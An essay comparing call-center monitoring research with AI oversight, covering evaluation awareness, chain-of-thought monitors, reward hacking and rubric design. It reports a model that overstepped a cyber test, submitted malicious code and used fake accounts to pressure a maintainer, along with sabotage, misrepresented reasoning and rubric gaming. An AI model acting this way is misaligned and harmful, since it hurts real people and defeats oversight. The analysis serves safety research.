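These studies establish that workers evade monitoring and describe how. They can't show how often, because the researchers were looking for resistance and coping, and neither Woodcock nor Hastings could compare the same workers with and without monitoring. That comparison requires an employer willing to change the monitoring and measure the effect.

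### What happened when the checks seemed to stop

A US fundraising company did this in 1994. It had 16 sites, and its employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues analyzed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002). The study included 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

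Callers earned a base salary plus a bonus based on how many pledges they obtained. The company paid the bonus before any money arrived, partly because its chief executive thought it unfair to make callers bear the risk that a donor wouldn't pay. A caller could therefore earn more by inventing pledges.

To discourage this, the company phoned back some donors within hours. It called a pledge suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied having pledged or had only wanted information. If the person confirmed the pledge but had changed their mind, the company attributed it to bad luck. At the end of each week, callers and their supervisors learned how many bad pledges the checks had found, and the company deducted these from the bonus. It rarely punished anyone further unless the number was unusually large.

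Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few checks would be enough. Over the previous 60 weeks, the company had already cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. For the experiment, it raised the share at four sites back to 25% without callers or their supervisors knowing, and told staff about only some of the results, so that it seemed to have checked far fewer pledges.

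| Site | Share staff seemed to see checked, first eight weeks | Share staff seemed to see checked, later weeks | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| D | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Twelve other sites | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Most research on evasion is limited because an employer who stops checking also stops finding out what workers do. This company avoided that problem by continuing to check while appearing to stop.

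The ratio of suspicious to verified pledges was 0.03 higher when the visible rate was zero than when it was 25%. This is a large increase, since the average ratio was 0.02. Callers obtained about four pledges an hour, so someone working 40 hours a week would have recorded roughly five more suspicious pledges a week.

The response to intermediate rates was less regular. Across all 16 sites, the estimated increase was 0.006 at a visible rate of 2%, 0.019 at 5% and 0.002 at 10%. If workers had simply cheated more as the company checked less, the increase should have been larger at 2% than at 5%. Twelve sites moved to 5% at the same time, so the estimate for that rate may also reflect other changes that summer.

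Nagin and colleagues also followed individuals, using a survey of 156 employees at the four experimental sites. At site D, suspicious pledges by these employees rose from 81 in the first week to 124 in the second. Cancellations by donors who had changed their minds fell from 40 to 27, so a run of unreliable donors can't explain the rise.

Each suspicious pledge that the company found but did not report was followed by 1.27 suspicious pledges from the same caller the next week, though over all the weeks of the experiment the figure was about 0.5. Some of this must reflect habit, since a person who regularly invents pledges will have some in both weeks. To exclude habit, Nagin and colleagues used only the differences in unreported pledges that came from the company's choice of visible rates, which a caller's habits couldn't affect, and got a figure between 0.7 and 0.8. Getting away with a false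 pledge therefore seems to have led to more of them, though the evidence comes from only four sites.

### How callers noticed, and why many did nothing

Nobody told the callers at site D that the checks had stopped, but they could work it out from their pay. Nagin and colleagues imagine a caller who reports 120 good pledges and 4 invented ones in a week, at a company that checks 10% of pledges and wrongly flags 8% of the good ones it checks. This caller would have no deductions in about one week in four. If the checks were still running, the probability that three such callers would all have no deductions in the same week would be 0.25³, or about 0.016.

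The 8% is probably too high, because only about 2% of pledges at the company were suspicious for any reason. At 2%, a caller would escape deductions in about half of all weeks, and three callers would all escape them in the same week about one week in eight. They would probably have needed more colleagues or a second week to be sure. The panopticon works only as long as the people inside can't learn how often anyone is watching, and an employer who acts on what it sees gives them a way to find out. Operators in the 1980s could find out faster if their equipment clicked when a supervisor joined the line.

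Many callers did not respond at all. At site D, 16 of the 39 surveyed employees had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. At the other three sites, where some checks were still visible, 24 of 117 did, which suggests roughly how many would have had more anyway. The typical caller had almost no suspicious pledges in any week, while the top 5% had about 3 to 10.

Nagin and colleagues explain this with a model of what a false pledge is worth to the caller. In simplified form, a caller invents one more pledge if

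(1 − m)·b > d + g

where m is the share of pledges the company checks, b is what a pledge adds to the bonus, d is the expected cost of a higher risk of dismissal, and g is how much the caller dislikes cheating. Cutting m from 10% to zero raises the left side only from 0.9b to b. The money therefore can't explain a sharp response, but the risk of dismissal disappears completely. People also tend to overrate small risks, so going from 2% to zero may feel like a bigger change than it is. And for a caller whose g is larger than b, no level of checking makes any difference.

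In the survey, callers answered questions about whether the company cared about its employees, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among callers with a favorable view, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 0.89 more the next week, compared with 1.60 among those with an unfavorable view. MIT Sloan Management Review reports this difference as 79% more bad calls, but the response to unreported pledges was 79% larger, not the total number of bad calls.

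Fear of losing the job doesn't seem to explain the difference. Callers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job had more to lose, yet they responded more strongly (1.31) than those who thought it would be easy (0.73). Nagin and colleagues suspect that callers who felt well treated were more reluctant to cheat the company. This agrees with Thiel's finding that monitoring did less harm among employees who thought their employer was fair. But these attitudes weren't randomly assigned, and people inclined to cheat may also be quicker to decide that their employer deserves it.

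A caller who invents pledges is gaming, and is also evading if they invent more when the checks seem to have stopped. A caller who invented two pledges every week, whatever the company did, would only be gaming. Mulholland's account of false sales in Ireland doesn't establish whether those workers would have stopped if someone had been checking.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in use, so if it behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will be too favorable. Awareness alone isn't evasion. A call-center operator who hears the click that signals monitoring is evading oversight only if they then handle the call differently.

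The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often its replies or written reasoning mention that the situation looks like a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Researchers can also show a model a mixture of tests and real conversations and ask it to label each one. They need both kinds because a model that labels everything a test will identify every test correctly. A model that labels 80 of 100 tests and 70 of 100 real conversations as tests can barely tell them apart.

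Neither method shows whether recognizing a test affects behavior. To find out, researchers have to keep the task the same and change the signs that it is a test, much as the fundraising company changed the visible rate of checking while continuing to check. This is difficult because tests almost always differ from real use in some way, such as by including an implausibly convenient temptation or a company with no history.

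An accident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually good case to study. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well models could break into computer systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see the full extent of their abilities. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

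*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, studied the model's reasoning and asked it questions about what the test covered. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

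This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, as an operator becomes more polite after hearing a click on the line. Mythos 5 behaved more like an operator who insults a caller and explains afterwards that they took the call for a training exercise. If the model attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt, the results would be weak evidence of how it treats people it recognizes as real.

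Järviniemi and colleagues also found some evidence against that explanation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The claim that everything was simulated therefore looks at least partly like an excuse, similar to those Khursheed and colleagues found in models rewarded for breaking their own rules. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated.

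Newer models may still behave differently when they think they are unobserved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized the test.

Suppose an older model attacks in 20 of 100 test runs and a newer one in 5 of 100. In 60 of its runs, the newer model's output mentions that it may be in a test, and it never attacks in those runs. All 5 attacks therefore come from the other 40 runs, a rate of 12.5%. That would still be an improvement on 20%, but a much smaller one than the overall drop to 5% suggests. The newer model's attack rate in real use could be higher than 12.5% if it also treated some of the 40 runs as tests without mentioning it. The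 rate could be lower if the runs that looked least like tests happened to give the model the strongest incentive to attack.

AISI has had the same difficulty in testing whether models undermine safety research. It found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and was more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. But AISI cautions that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that models behave differently because they recognize an evaluation.

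A bad result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. A model that misbehaves in a realistic test is at least capable of misbehaving in similar situations. If it behaves well, the developer still has to check whether it also does so in ordinary use. The developer can score a random sample of real conversations, using a scorer kept out of training, and compare the results with those from tests. This works for common faults but not for rare ones. If a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including a case.

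Developers also rely on a model's written reasoning, which provided much of the evidence on Mythos 5. That evidence easily becomes unreliable, because training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can hide misconduct without ending it.

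## Scores used to coach and scores used to reward

Whether a monitor stays reliable depends partly on how its owner uses the scores. A supervisor who hears a worker give the wrong refund deadline can explain the right one or cut the worker's bonus. In coaching, people use scores to find and fix faults. When scores are used to reward, they determine a worker's pay or punishment, or an AI model's reward in training.

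Many call centers use the same score to coach workers and to reward them, but the two uses may do different kinds of harm. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer could stop workers from neglecting unscored tasks by keeping the scorecard and dropping the bonus. But being listened to may also wear workers down even if it has no consequences, and dropping the bonus wouldn't prevent that.

### Monitored and unmonitored workers

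Two meta-analyses pool the research on electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. Brackets below give 95% confidence intervals.

| Correlation of monitoring with | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
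|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behavior | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that the average monitored worker felt more stress than about 59% of the unmonitored ones. At a correlation of 0.19, that share would be about 65%. These effects are modest, but many people work under monitoring for years.

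The two analyses seem to disagree about task performance, a narrower measure that leaves out things like helping colleagues. The 2020 analysis found a small gain (a correlation of 0.11), but the gain came from studies that monitored the person, for example by camera or location tracking (0.19). Where employers monitored the task itself, as call centers mostly do, the correlation was 0.01. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand washing in hospitals because it is one well-defined behavior and not a whole job. If monitoring works best on such behaviors, leaving them out lowers the average.

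The version Ravid and colleagues later published, with 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) found a positive link, but it covered monitoring that gives workers feedback. In Siegel and colleagues' six samples with feedback, the correlation was 0.05, with an interval that included zero. That is compatible with a small benefit, like the slightly higher scores Bhave found among workers whom assessors rated more often.

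Siegel and colleagues offer one explanation, that an average near zero could hide gains on the monitored work and losses elsewhere. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both quality and quantity, so their data don't show a simple trade of quality for quantity. But 11 of the 15 samples that measured quality came from laboratories, and a study can measure quality only in the parts of a task that it records.

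The figure for counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources, has the weakest support of the four. It comes from 11 samples in which employees or their coworkers reported the misconduct. Only one was a laboratory study, so the figure may partly reflect employers monitoring more where staff already misbehave.

### How much of the harm comes from the consequences

A direct test would monitor two groups identically and tie pay to the scores of only one. Siegel and colleagues found no research on how monitoring and performance pay work together, and they say the same gap exists for consequences such as layoffs. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

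Monitoring correlated with stress in field studies (0.16) but not in laboratory studies (0.00). Many laboratory studies attach no consequences to the results, so the difference could mean that consequences cause the stress. It could also mean that short laboratory tasks, such as those with wooden pegs or paper planes, cause little stress.

The 2020 analysis instead sorted studies by what workers knew about the purpose of the monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.15 when the purpose was to judge performance and 0.19 when workers were given no purpose. This suggests that being watched is stressful in itself, unless workers who are given no reason assume the worst. None of the studies of monitoring for training and development measured stress, so the analysis can't compare the stress of being monitored for coaching with the stress of being monitored for evaluation,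 which is the comparison that matters most here.

The evidence that coaching workers with feedback makes monitoring worse for them is weak. Monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, and its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. But all the samples without feedback came from laboratories and nearly all of those with feedback came from workplaces, so the comparison is mostly between laboratories and real jobs. The evidence on performance targets is also thin, because only two samples, with 120 people in total, had targets. Monitoring's correlation with satisfaction was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without them.

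O'Brady and Doellgast's survey is more relevant because everyone in it worked in a monitored job. They asked 1,894 US call-center workers at six telecommunications employers whether managers used monitoring to develop workers' skills and whether the metrics were reasonable. The answers averaged 1.96 and 2.51 on scales from 1 to 5, so these workers generally saw little coaching and doubted the metrics.

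Workers who reported one standard deviation more developmental use were, on average, 0.23 standard deviations less emotionally exhausted. Perceived fairness accounted for about a third of that link, since workers who got more coaching also found the metrics more reasonable. Fairness had a somewhat stronger link of its own to lower exhaustion (0.29). Employers may therefore gain less than they hope from coaching with a scorecard that workers find unreasonable.

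Only 5.4% of the workers invited took part, and each answered all the questions at one time. An exhausted worker may judge both the metrics and the coaching more harshly. But the result fits earlier work that O'Brady and Doellgast cite. In a 2002 call-center study, for example, Holman and colleagues found less anxiety, depression and exhaustion where managers used monitoring to develop workers instead of disciplining them.

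One union representative they interviewed said that corrective action was much less about improving calls than about moving employees up to a higher level of discipline. The label "coaching" may not mean much, since a supervisor can call a meeting a coaching session and still write down what happened for use in a later dismissal. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digitally managed work, concludes that developmental feedback reduces workers' autonomy less when employers keep it separate from automatic discipline.

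Consequences can also change the scores. Supervisors tend to rate more generously when a rating decides someone's pay, which makes the rating less useful for finding out who needs help.

Most likely, being watched causes some of the stress and punitive or unfair use adds to it, but nobody can yet say how much each contributes. Gaming and metric fixation depend more clearly on the consequences, as the experiment with the Chicago callers showed.

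### Training on a scorer or holding it out

An AI developer can separate the two uses more cleanly than a call center can. The developer can test a model with a held-out scorer, like the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, which is kept out of training so that the model can't adapt to it. But the developer then can't use that scorer to train away the faults it reveals.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is an essay on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought". It accepts that training on a proxy for good behavior can produce good behavior, but also partly favors misbehavior the proxy can't detect.

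Suppose a chatbot makes a certain mistake in 5,000 of every 100,000 conversations, and a scorer catches 4,000 of them. The developer trains the chatbot on the scorer's ratings until the scorer catches only 400. The other 3,600 mistakes may all have disappeared, or half of them may have taken a form that the scorer misses.

| Mistakes per 100,000 conversations | Before training | After, good case | After, bad case |
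|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the scorer | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Missed by the scorer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,400 | 3,200 |

The scorer gives the same result in both cases, so the developer needs another check to tell the cases apart. People who read a random sample of 1,000 conversations would expect to find about 14 mistakes in the good case and 32 in the bad one.

Even in the bad case, users encounter fewer mistakes than before. Leaving the fault uncorrected to keep the scorer reliable would have meant 1,800 more mistakes, which isn't worth it when the mistake is a wrong refund deadline. It might be worth it for deception or sabotage, because a developer who can see that a model deceives people can restrict or withdraw it, and hidden deception may do far more damage than visible deception.

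*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that using a lie detector in training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. In one example the researchers examined closely, the detector responded strongly to whether a statement was true but also somewhat to irrelevant cues, and they could write an example by hand that exploited this. A model in training can find such cues by trial and error. A more robust detector leaves fewer of them to find, which is why Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is.

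The best argument for holding a scorer out of training is about selection. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates it with the example of looking for a French speaker on the street. If you ask people to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French, but the first to succeed may have looked it up if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and a large prize.

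The same reasoning works for models. Let p be the share of a developer's training runs that produce a well-behaved model, a the chance that such a model passes the test, and b the chance that a badly behaved one passes. Among models that pass a held-out test, the share that are well behaved is

p·a ÷ [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

With p at 30%, a at 90% and b at 30%, the share of passing models that are good is 0.27 ÷ 0.48, or about 56%. If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, and the training only teaches the bad ones to pass, that share is 30%, the same as before the test, so passing no longer helps identify good models.

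A held-out test helps little if the developer rarely produces good models. In the essay's example, only 1% of models are well behaved and these are twice as likely to pass as the rest, so only about 2% of the models that pass are well behaved. The calculation assumes that the developer discards a failed model and trains a new one in the same way. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is slowly selecting for whatever passes, though with far less pressure than training on every score.

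A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against a strict division between the two uses. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behavior, so nobody can keep all of them out of training. Developers have to choose which proxies to train on and which to hold back, and that choice affects how well they can measure a model and how much retraining costs.

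Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a developer who never trained against known faults would miss out on safety improvements. In August 2026 the company reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten known failures in other models. For deception, the agents' best method preserved the model's capabilities and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The model remained safer in a separate multi-turn audit, so the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to raise.

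For most faults, it is probably right to train with one set of measures and check with another. The second set is useful only if it catches faults that the first misses. A developer could test this by training a model against one detector and then measuring how much worse the other detectors became at finding the remaining misconduct. If they all got worse together, they would not be much use as independent checks.

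### Dropping criteria at random

Developers who do train on a rubric can make the score harder to exploit. Stronger judges help, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, but cost more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method, ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step.

The judge still marks every criterion. The training program then removes a fraction f of them, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

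R = Σ mₖ·wₖ·gₖ ÷ Σ mₖ·wₖ

The weights wₖ and verdicts gₖ are the same as in the earlier reward formula, while mₖ is 1 if the program keeps criterion k and 0 if it drops it. All 16 responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The program draws a new selection at the next step, which is meant to prevent a trick that satisfies one criterion from being rewarded every time.

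Suppose the program uses the hypothetical scorecard from the first section (ten scripted items at 6 points each, "problem resolved" at 40) and keeps six of the eleven items at each step.

| Items that count | Points for solving the problem without the script | Points for the full script without a solution |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 40 | 60 |
| Six, including "problem resolved" (6 steps in 11) | 40 | 30 |
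| Six, without "problem resolved" (5 steps in 11) | 0 | 36 |

The reply that solves the problem now scores highest in a little over half of the steps, but it averages 21.8 points against 32.7 for the empty script, the same ratio as before. Dropout makes the reward less predictable without correcting bad weights. The actual training program also rescales each group's scores by their spread, so the final effect depends on the other replies in the group.

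Dropout likewise adds the most noise to a response whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, and less to one that is slightly better on many. That discourages gaming a single criterion, but it would also make training less steady on "problem resolved", the heaviest and most important item. Yang, Guo and colleagues consider the noise a plausible but unproven reason why dropout works.

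The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much to run, scored the models on questions from different benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

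| Stronger judge's score (%) | No dropout: best | No dropout: average of steps 400–600 | Half dropped: best | Half dropped: average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
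| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the later scores in five of the six comparisons, by up to 7 points, and almost never lowered scores on the training rubric. In the largest science run, it also reduced the share of criteria that the weak judge wrongly credited from 37% to 30%.

However, the model still got worse after its peak. Training the largest model without dropout and stopping at its best science score would have given 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that dropout preserved later in training. Stopping in time therefore matters more than dropout for developers who can arrange occasional checks by a stronger judge. Dropout is most useful to those who can't, or who have other reasons to keep training. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

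Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and a rate of 60% left the medical score slightly lower than no dropout. Concentrating the reward on the criteria that best distinguished between responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. This may be because a model's responses often differ on the criteria it is just learning to game.

Rubrics often include several criteria that reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and the program drops each with a probability of one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the summary goes unrewarded half the time. Block Dropout raised the stronger judge's scores further for every model size.

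### Attacking a rubric before using it

Random dropping leaves a badly written criterion in the rubric. The alternative is to find the bad criteria before training starts. Developers often have a language model write the rubrics because expert time is expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such rubrics reward a dishonest answer.

They wrote tasks that nobody could answer honestly from the documents supplied. One asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no chance. An attacking model that could read the rubric gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

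A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of 11 models had written them. Warning the models about such errors didn't eliminate them.

These rates don't apply to ordinary rubrics, because every task was a trap. They also depend heavily on who decides what counts as dishonest. For the same 45 rubrics and the same attacks, one checking setup found exploitation in 33% of cases, while two others found it in 67% and 76%. The test is better at exposing particular faults than at measuring how common they are.

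*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to repair rubrics. One AI agent writes a bad response that earns full marks. For example, if the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the response might name Paris but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms that the response is seriously flawed. Another agent then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad response loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

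To test the rubrics, the researchers checked how often each one gave the better of two responses the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The attacks seem to matter, since the figure was only 72.8% when the agents wrote test responses without trying to exploit the rubric. Models trained on repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

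A repaired rubric still ranks almost a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and the repair process can only fix faults that the attacker thinks of. But unlike dropout, the process can add a requirement that the original author forgot. Call centers could borrow the method by asking an experienced worker, who probably knows several examples already, to come up with a call that earns full marks but leaves the customer no better off.

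### Secret scorecards for people

A call center could also copy Rubric Dropout by scoring a different, undisclosed selection of items each month. Workers couldn't concentrate on the few items that count, and might pay more attention to the whole call. But this would take a good deal of information away from workers, which dropout doesn't do to models in training because they don't see their rubrics anyway.

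It would also make pay less predictable. On the hypothetical scorecard, a worker who solves every problem and completes the same eight scripted items on each call scores a steady 88%. If managers secretly drew six of the eleven items to score each month, that score could range from 67% to 100% without any change in the work. Such swings largely average out over the hundreds of steps in a model's training, but a single draw could decide a worker's bonus for the month.

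Secrecy also seems to worsen workers' attitudes toward their jobs and employers. Ravid and colleagues found that more open monitoring was associated with higher job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.38), a stronger sense of the employer's support (0.37), more commitment (0.29) and a greater sense of fairness (0.22). Workers also thought monitoring was fairer when they had some control over how and when it took place (0.26). Openness in these studies covers the purpose and timing of monitoring as well as the criteria, so the figures don't isolate the effect of keeping the scorecard secret. Too few studies measured stress to say whether openness reduces it.

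There is also no evidence here that keeping the criteria secret improves the work. Openness had a slight positive correlation with performance (0.10), but the interval included zero. Gaming, the main thing that secret criteria might prevent, was not measured.

An employer can publish every item and its weight and still keep some of the unpredictability by choosing at random which calls to score. Random selection has a drawback, because the workers whom O'Brady and Doellgast interviewed preferred supervisors to plug in at the desk, where the workers could see who was listening. If the employer also wants to vary the items, it could limit that to coaching sessions, where an unlucky draw leads to a conversation instead of a lost bonus.

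## Whether evidence about workers applies to AI models

Scoring a random part of the list helps when training a model but would probably upset call-center staff. If people and models react so differently to the same rule, evidence about workers may be a poor guide to models. The case for relying on it has three premises:

1. A scorecard and a rubric each capture only part of what the employer or developer wants.
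2. Some call-center responses come from pressure to raise an incomplete score, not from anything peculiar to people.
3. Training a model on a conduct scorer applies that pressure.

If these are true, responses that come from pressure alone should recur in models trained on conduct scorers. Responses that need human traits, such as getting tired or resenting a supervisor, should recur only if models have something that works the same way. This argument is about the kinds of response, not their frequency. A model might game its rubric far more or far less often than the Chicago callers falsified their records.

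### Scores that leave things out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) treat an AI system's reward as a contract between the system and its developer, and attribute reward hacking to gaps in that contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which builds a formal model of a developer choosing a reward, calls their work mostly a conceptual framework. That seems fair, since the comparison explains why gaps matter but not how much.

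Gaps in human contracts often do little harm because law and custom supply the missing terms. A scorecard may not forbid giving a caller's new address to her ex-husband, but a worker knows not to. In 2018, before today's chatbots existed, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could fill such gaps as people do. Models that have learned from huge amounts of human writing already follow many unwritten rules, so a developer now has to worry about whether training on an incomplete score makes them less likely to follow those rules.

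The evidence about workers apparently applied to an AI model in one medical experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on the usual kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly stated an emergency referral, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

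A developer can reply that rubrics could be improved. The same researchers tested this by changing how the criteria combine. When points are added up, a response can make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Their alternative groups related criteria and awards points only if the response meets all of them. It also adds a "failure clause" naming a fault that cancels the group's points. Before training the model, they edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed.

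| Edit to the answer | Change when points add up | Change with groups and failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved either reward by about one point. Deleting the key advice therefore lowered the ordinary sum by no more than rewording could raise it.

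Grouping would also help with the hypothetical call-center scorecard. Suppose "problem resolved" (40 points), "restate the problem" (6) and "warn of any delay" (6) form one group. An agent who does those three things and nothing else earns 52 points with or without grouping. An agent who completes the whole script without solving the problem earns 60 points without grouping but 48 with it. Grouping therefore ranks the better agent higher, although it is harsh on an agent who solves the problem but forgets to restate it.

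With groups and failure clauses, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the usual ones. Better design therefore recovered a good part of the loss, but not most of it. The untrained model's score of 54.1 is a slightly inflated baseline, because its cautious answers failed most of the usual criteria.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into aspects of quality and found a similar pattern, with some aspects getting worse as the total improved. They proposed comparing responses on each aspect separately when an aspect has too few criteria, and inferring aspects that have no criteria from overall preferences between responses. Their experiments in chat, science and medicine generally produced better responses, so developers can fill some gaps in their rubrics.

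An incomplete score doesn't always do net harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric compared the trained and untrained models. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either judge.

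Rubrics may leave out more as models take on more complicated work. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that each tool an AI agent can use adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. An agent with 10 tools could have 55 things to check, and one with 40 tools could have 820. A developer who writes five criteria per tool would cover 91% of them for the first agent and 24% for the second. These percentages probably understate coverage, since a single check that the customer received the refund covers many pairs of tools at once.

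### A scorer that hears every call

If a scorer heard every call in full and never misapplied an item, there would be no sampling error. Workers couldn't behave worse on unheard calls or game the score in ways that depend on a careless rater. But on the six-minute call, reading out the whole script would still be the best way to raise the score, because hearing more calls doesn't change how many points each item is worth.

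The scorer still has no information about whether the caller's phone works the next day. Suppose it also had that information, and gave one overall mark instead of adding up items. Wang and Huang consider this objection and reply that a single mark loses the most information, since it reduces every aspect of quality to one number.

Their reply doesn't work as stated. In their own model, the developer's goal is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the aspects of quality, so a scorer that reported exactly that number would give the AI nothing to exploit. But nobody can easily check whether a scorer giving an overall mark weights each aspect properly, and the judges who disagreed about science answers evidently weighted them differently. So the first premise holds for the scorers developers actually have, although a score without gaps is logically possible.

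### A worker with no feelings

Imagine a worker who never tires, feels no resentment, has no friends at work, and cares only about the score. This worker would read the whole script on the six-minute call, accept any credit a careless rater offered, transfer furious callers before the satisfaction survey, and express regret on every call. They wouldn't burn out, return coins late to get even with a distrustful employer, or warn colleagues that a supervisor was coming.

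Metric fixation and gaming require only a score that misses part of the quality it is meant to measure and something that pushes the score up. Evasion also requires a way to tell which calls are scored. Exhaustion and retaliation require a worker who can suffer or take offense.

Human traits can prevent bad responses to a score as well as cause them. Many callers at the fundraising company invented no pledges even when the checks seemed to stop, presumably because they disliked cheating. The worker in the thought experiment, who has no feelings, would have invented as many as possible. If a model lacks the traits that restrain people, it could respond more strongly to a flawed score than they do.

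Wang and Huang's proof covers both possibilities. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks to AI, and assume only that quality has several aspects, that the score covers some of them, that the model responds to the score, and that its resources are limited. Each task then has an effective weight:

scored task: λ·r + (1 − λ)·w

unscored task: (1 − λ)·w

Here w is how much the developer values the task, r is how much the score rewards it, and λ is how much the score, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the model's behavior. Whenever λ is above zero, the model does not make the best use of its resources.

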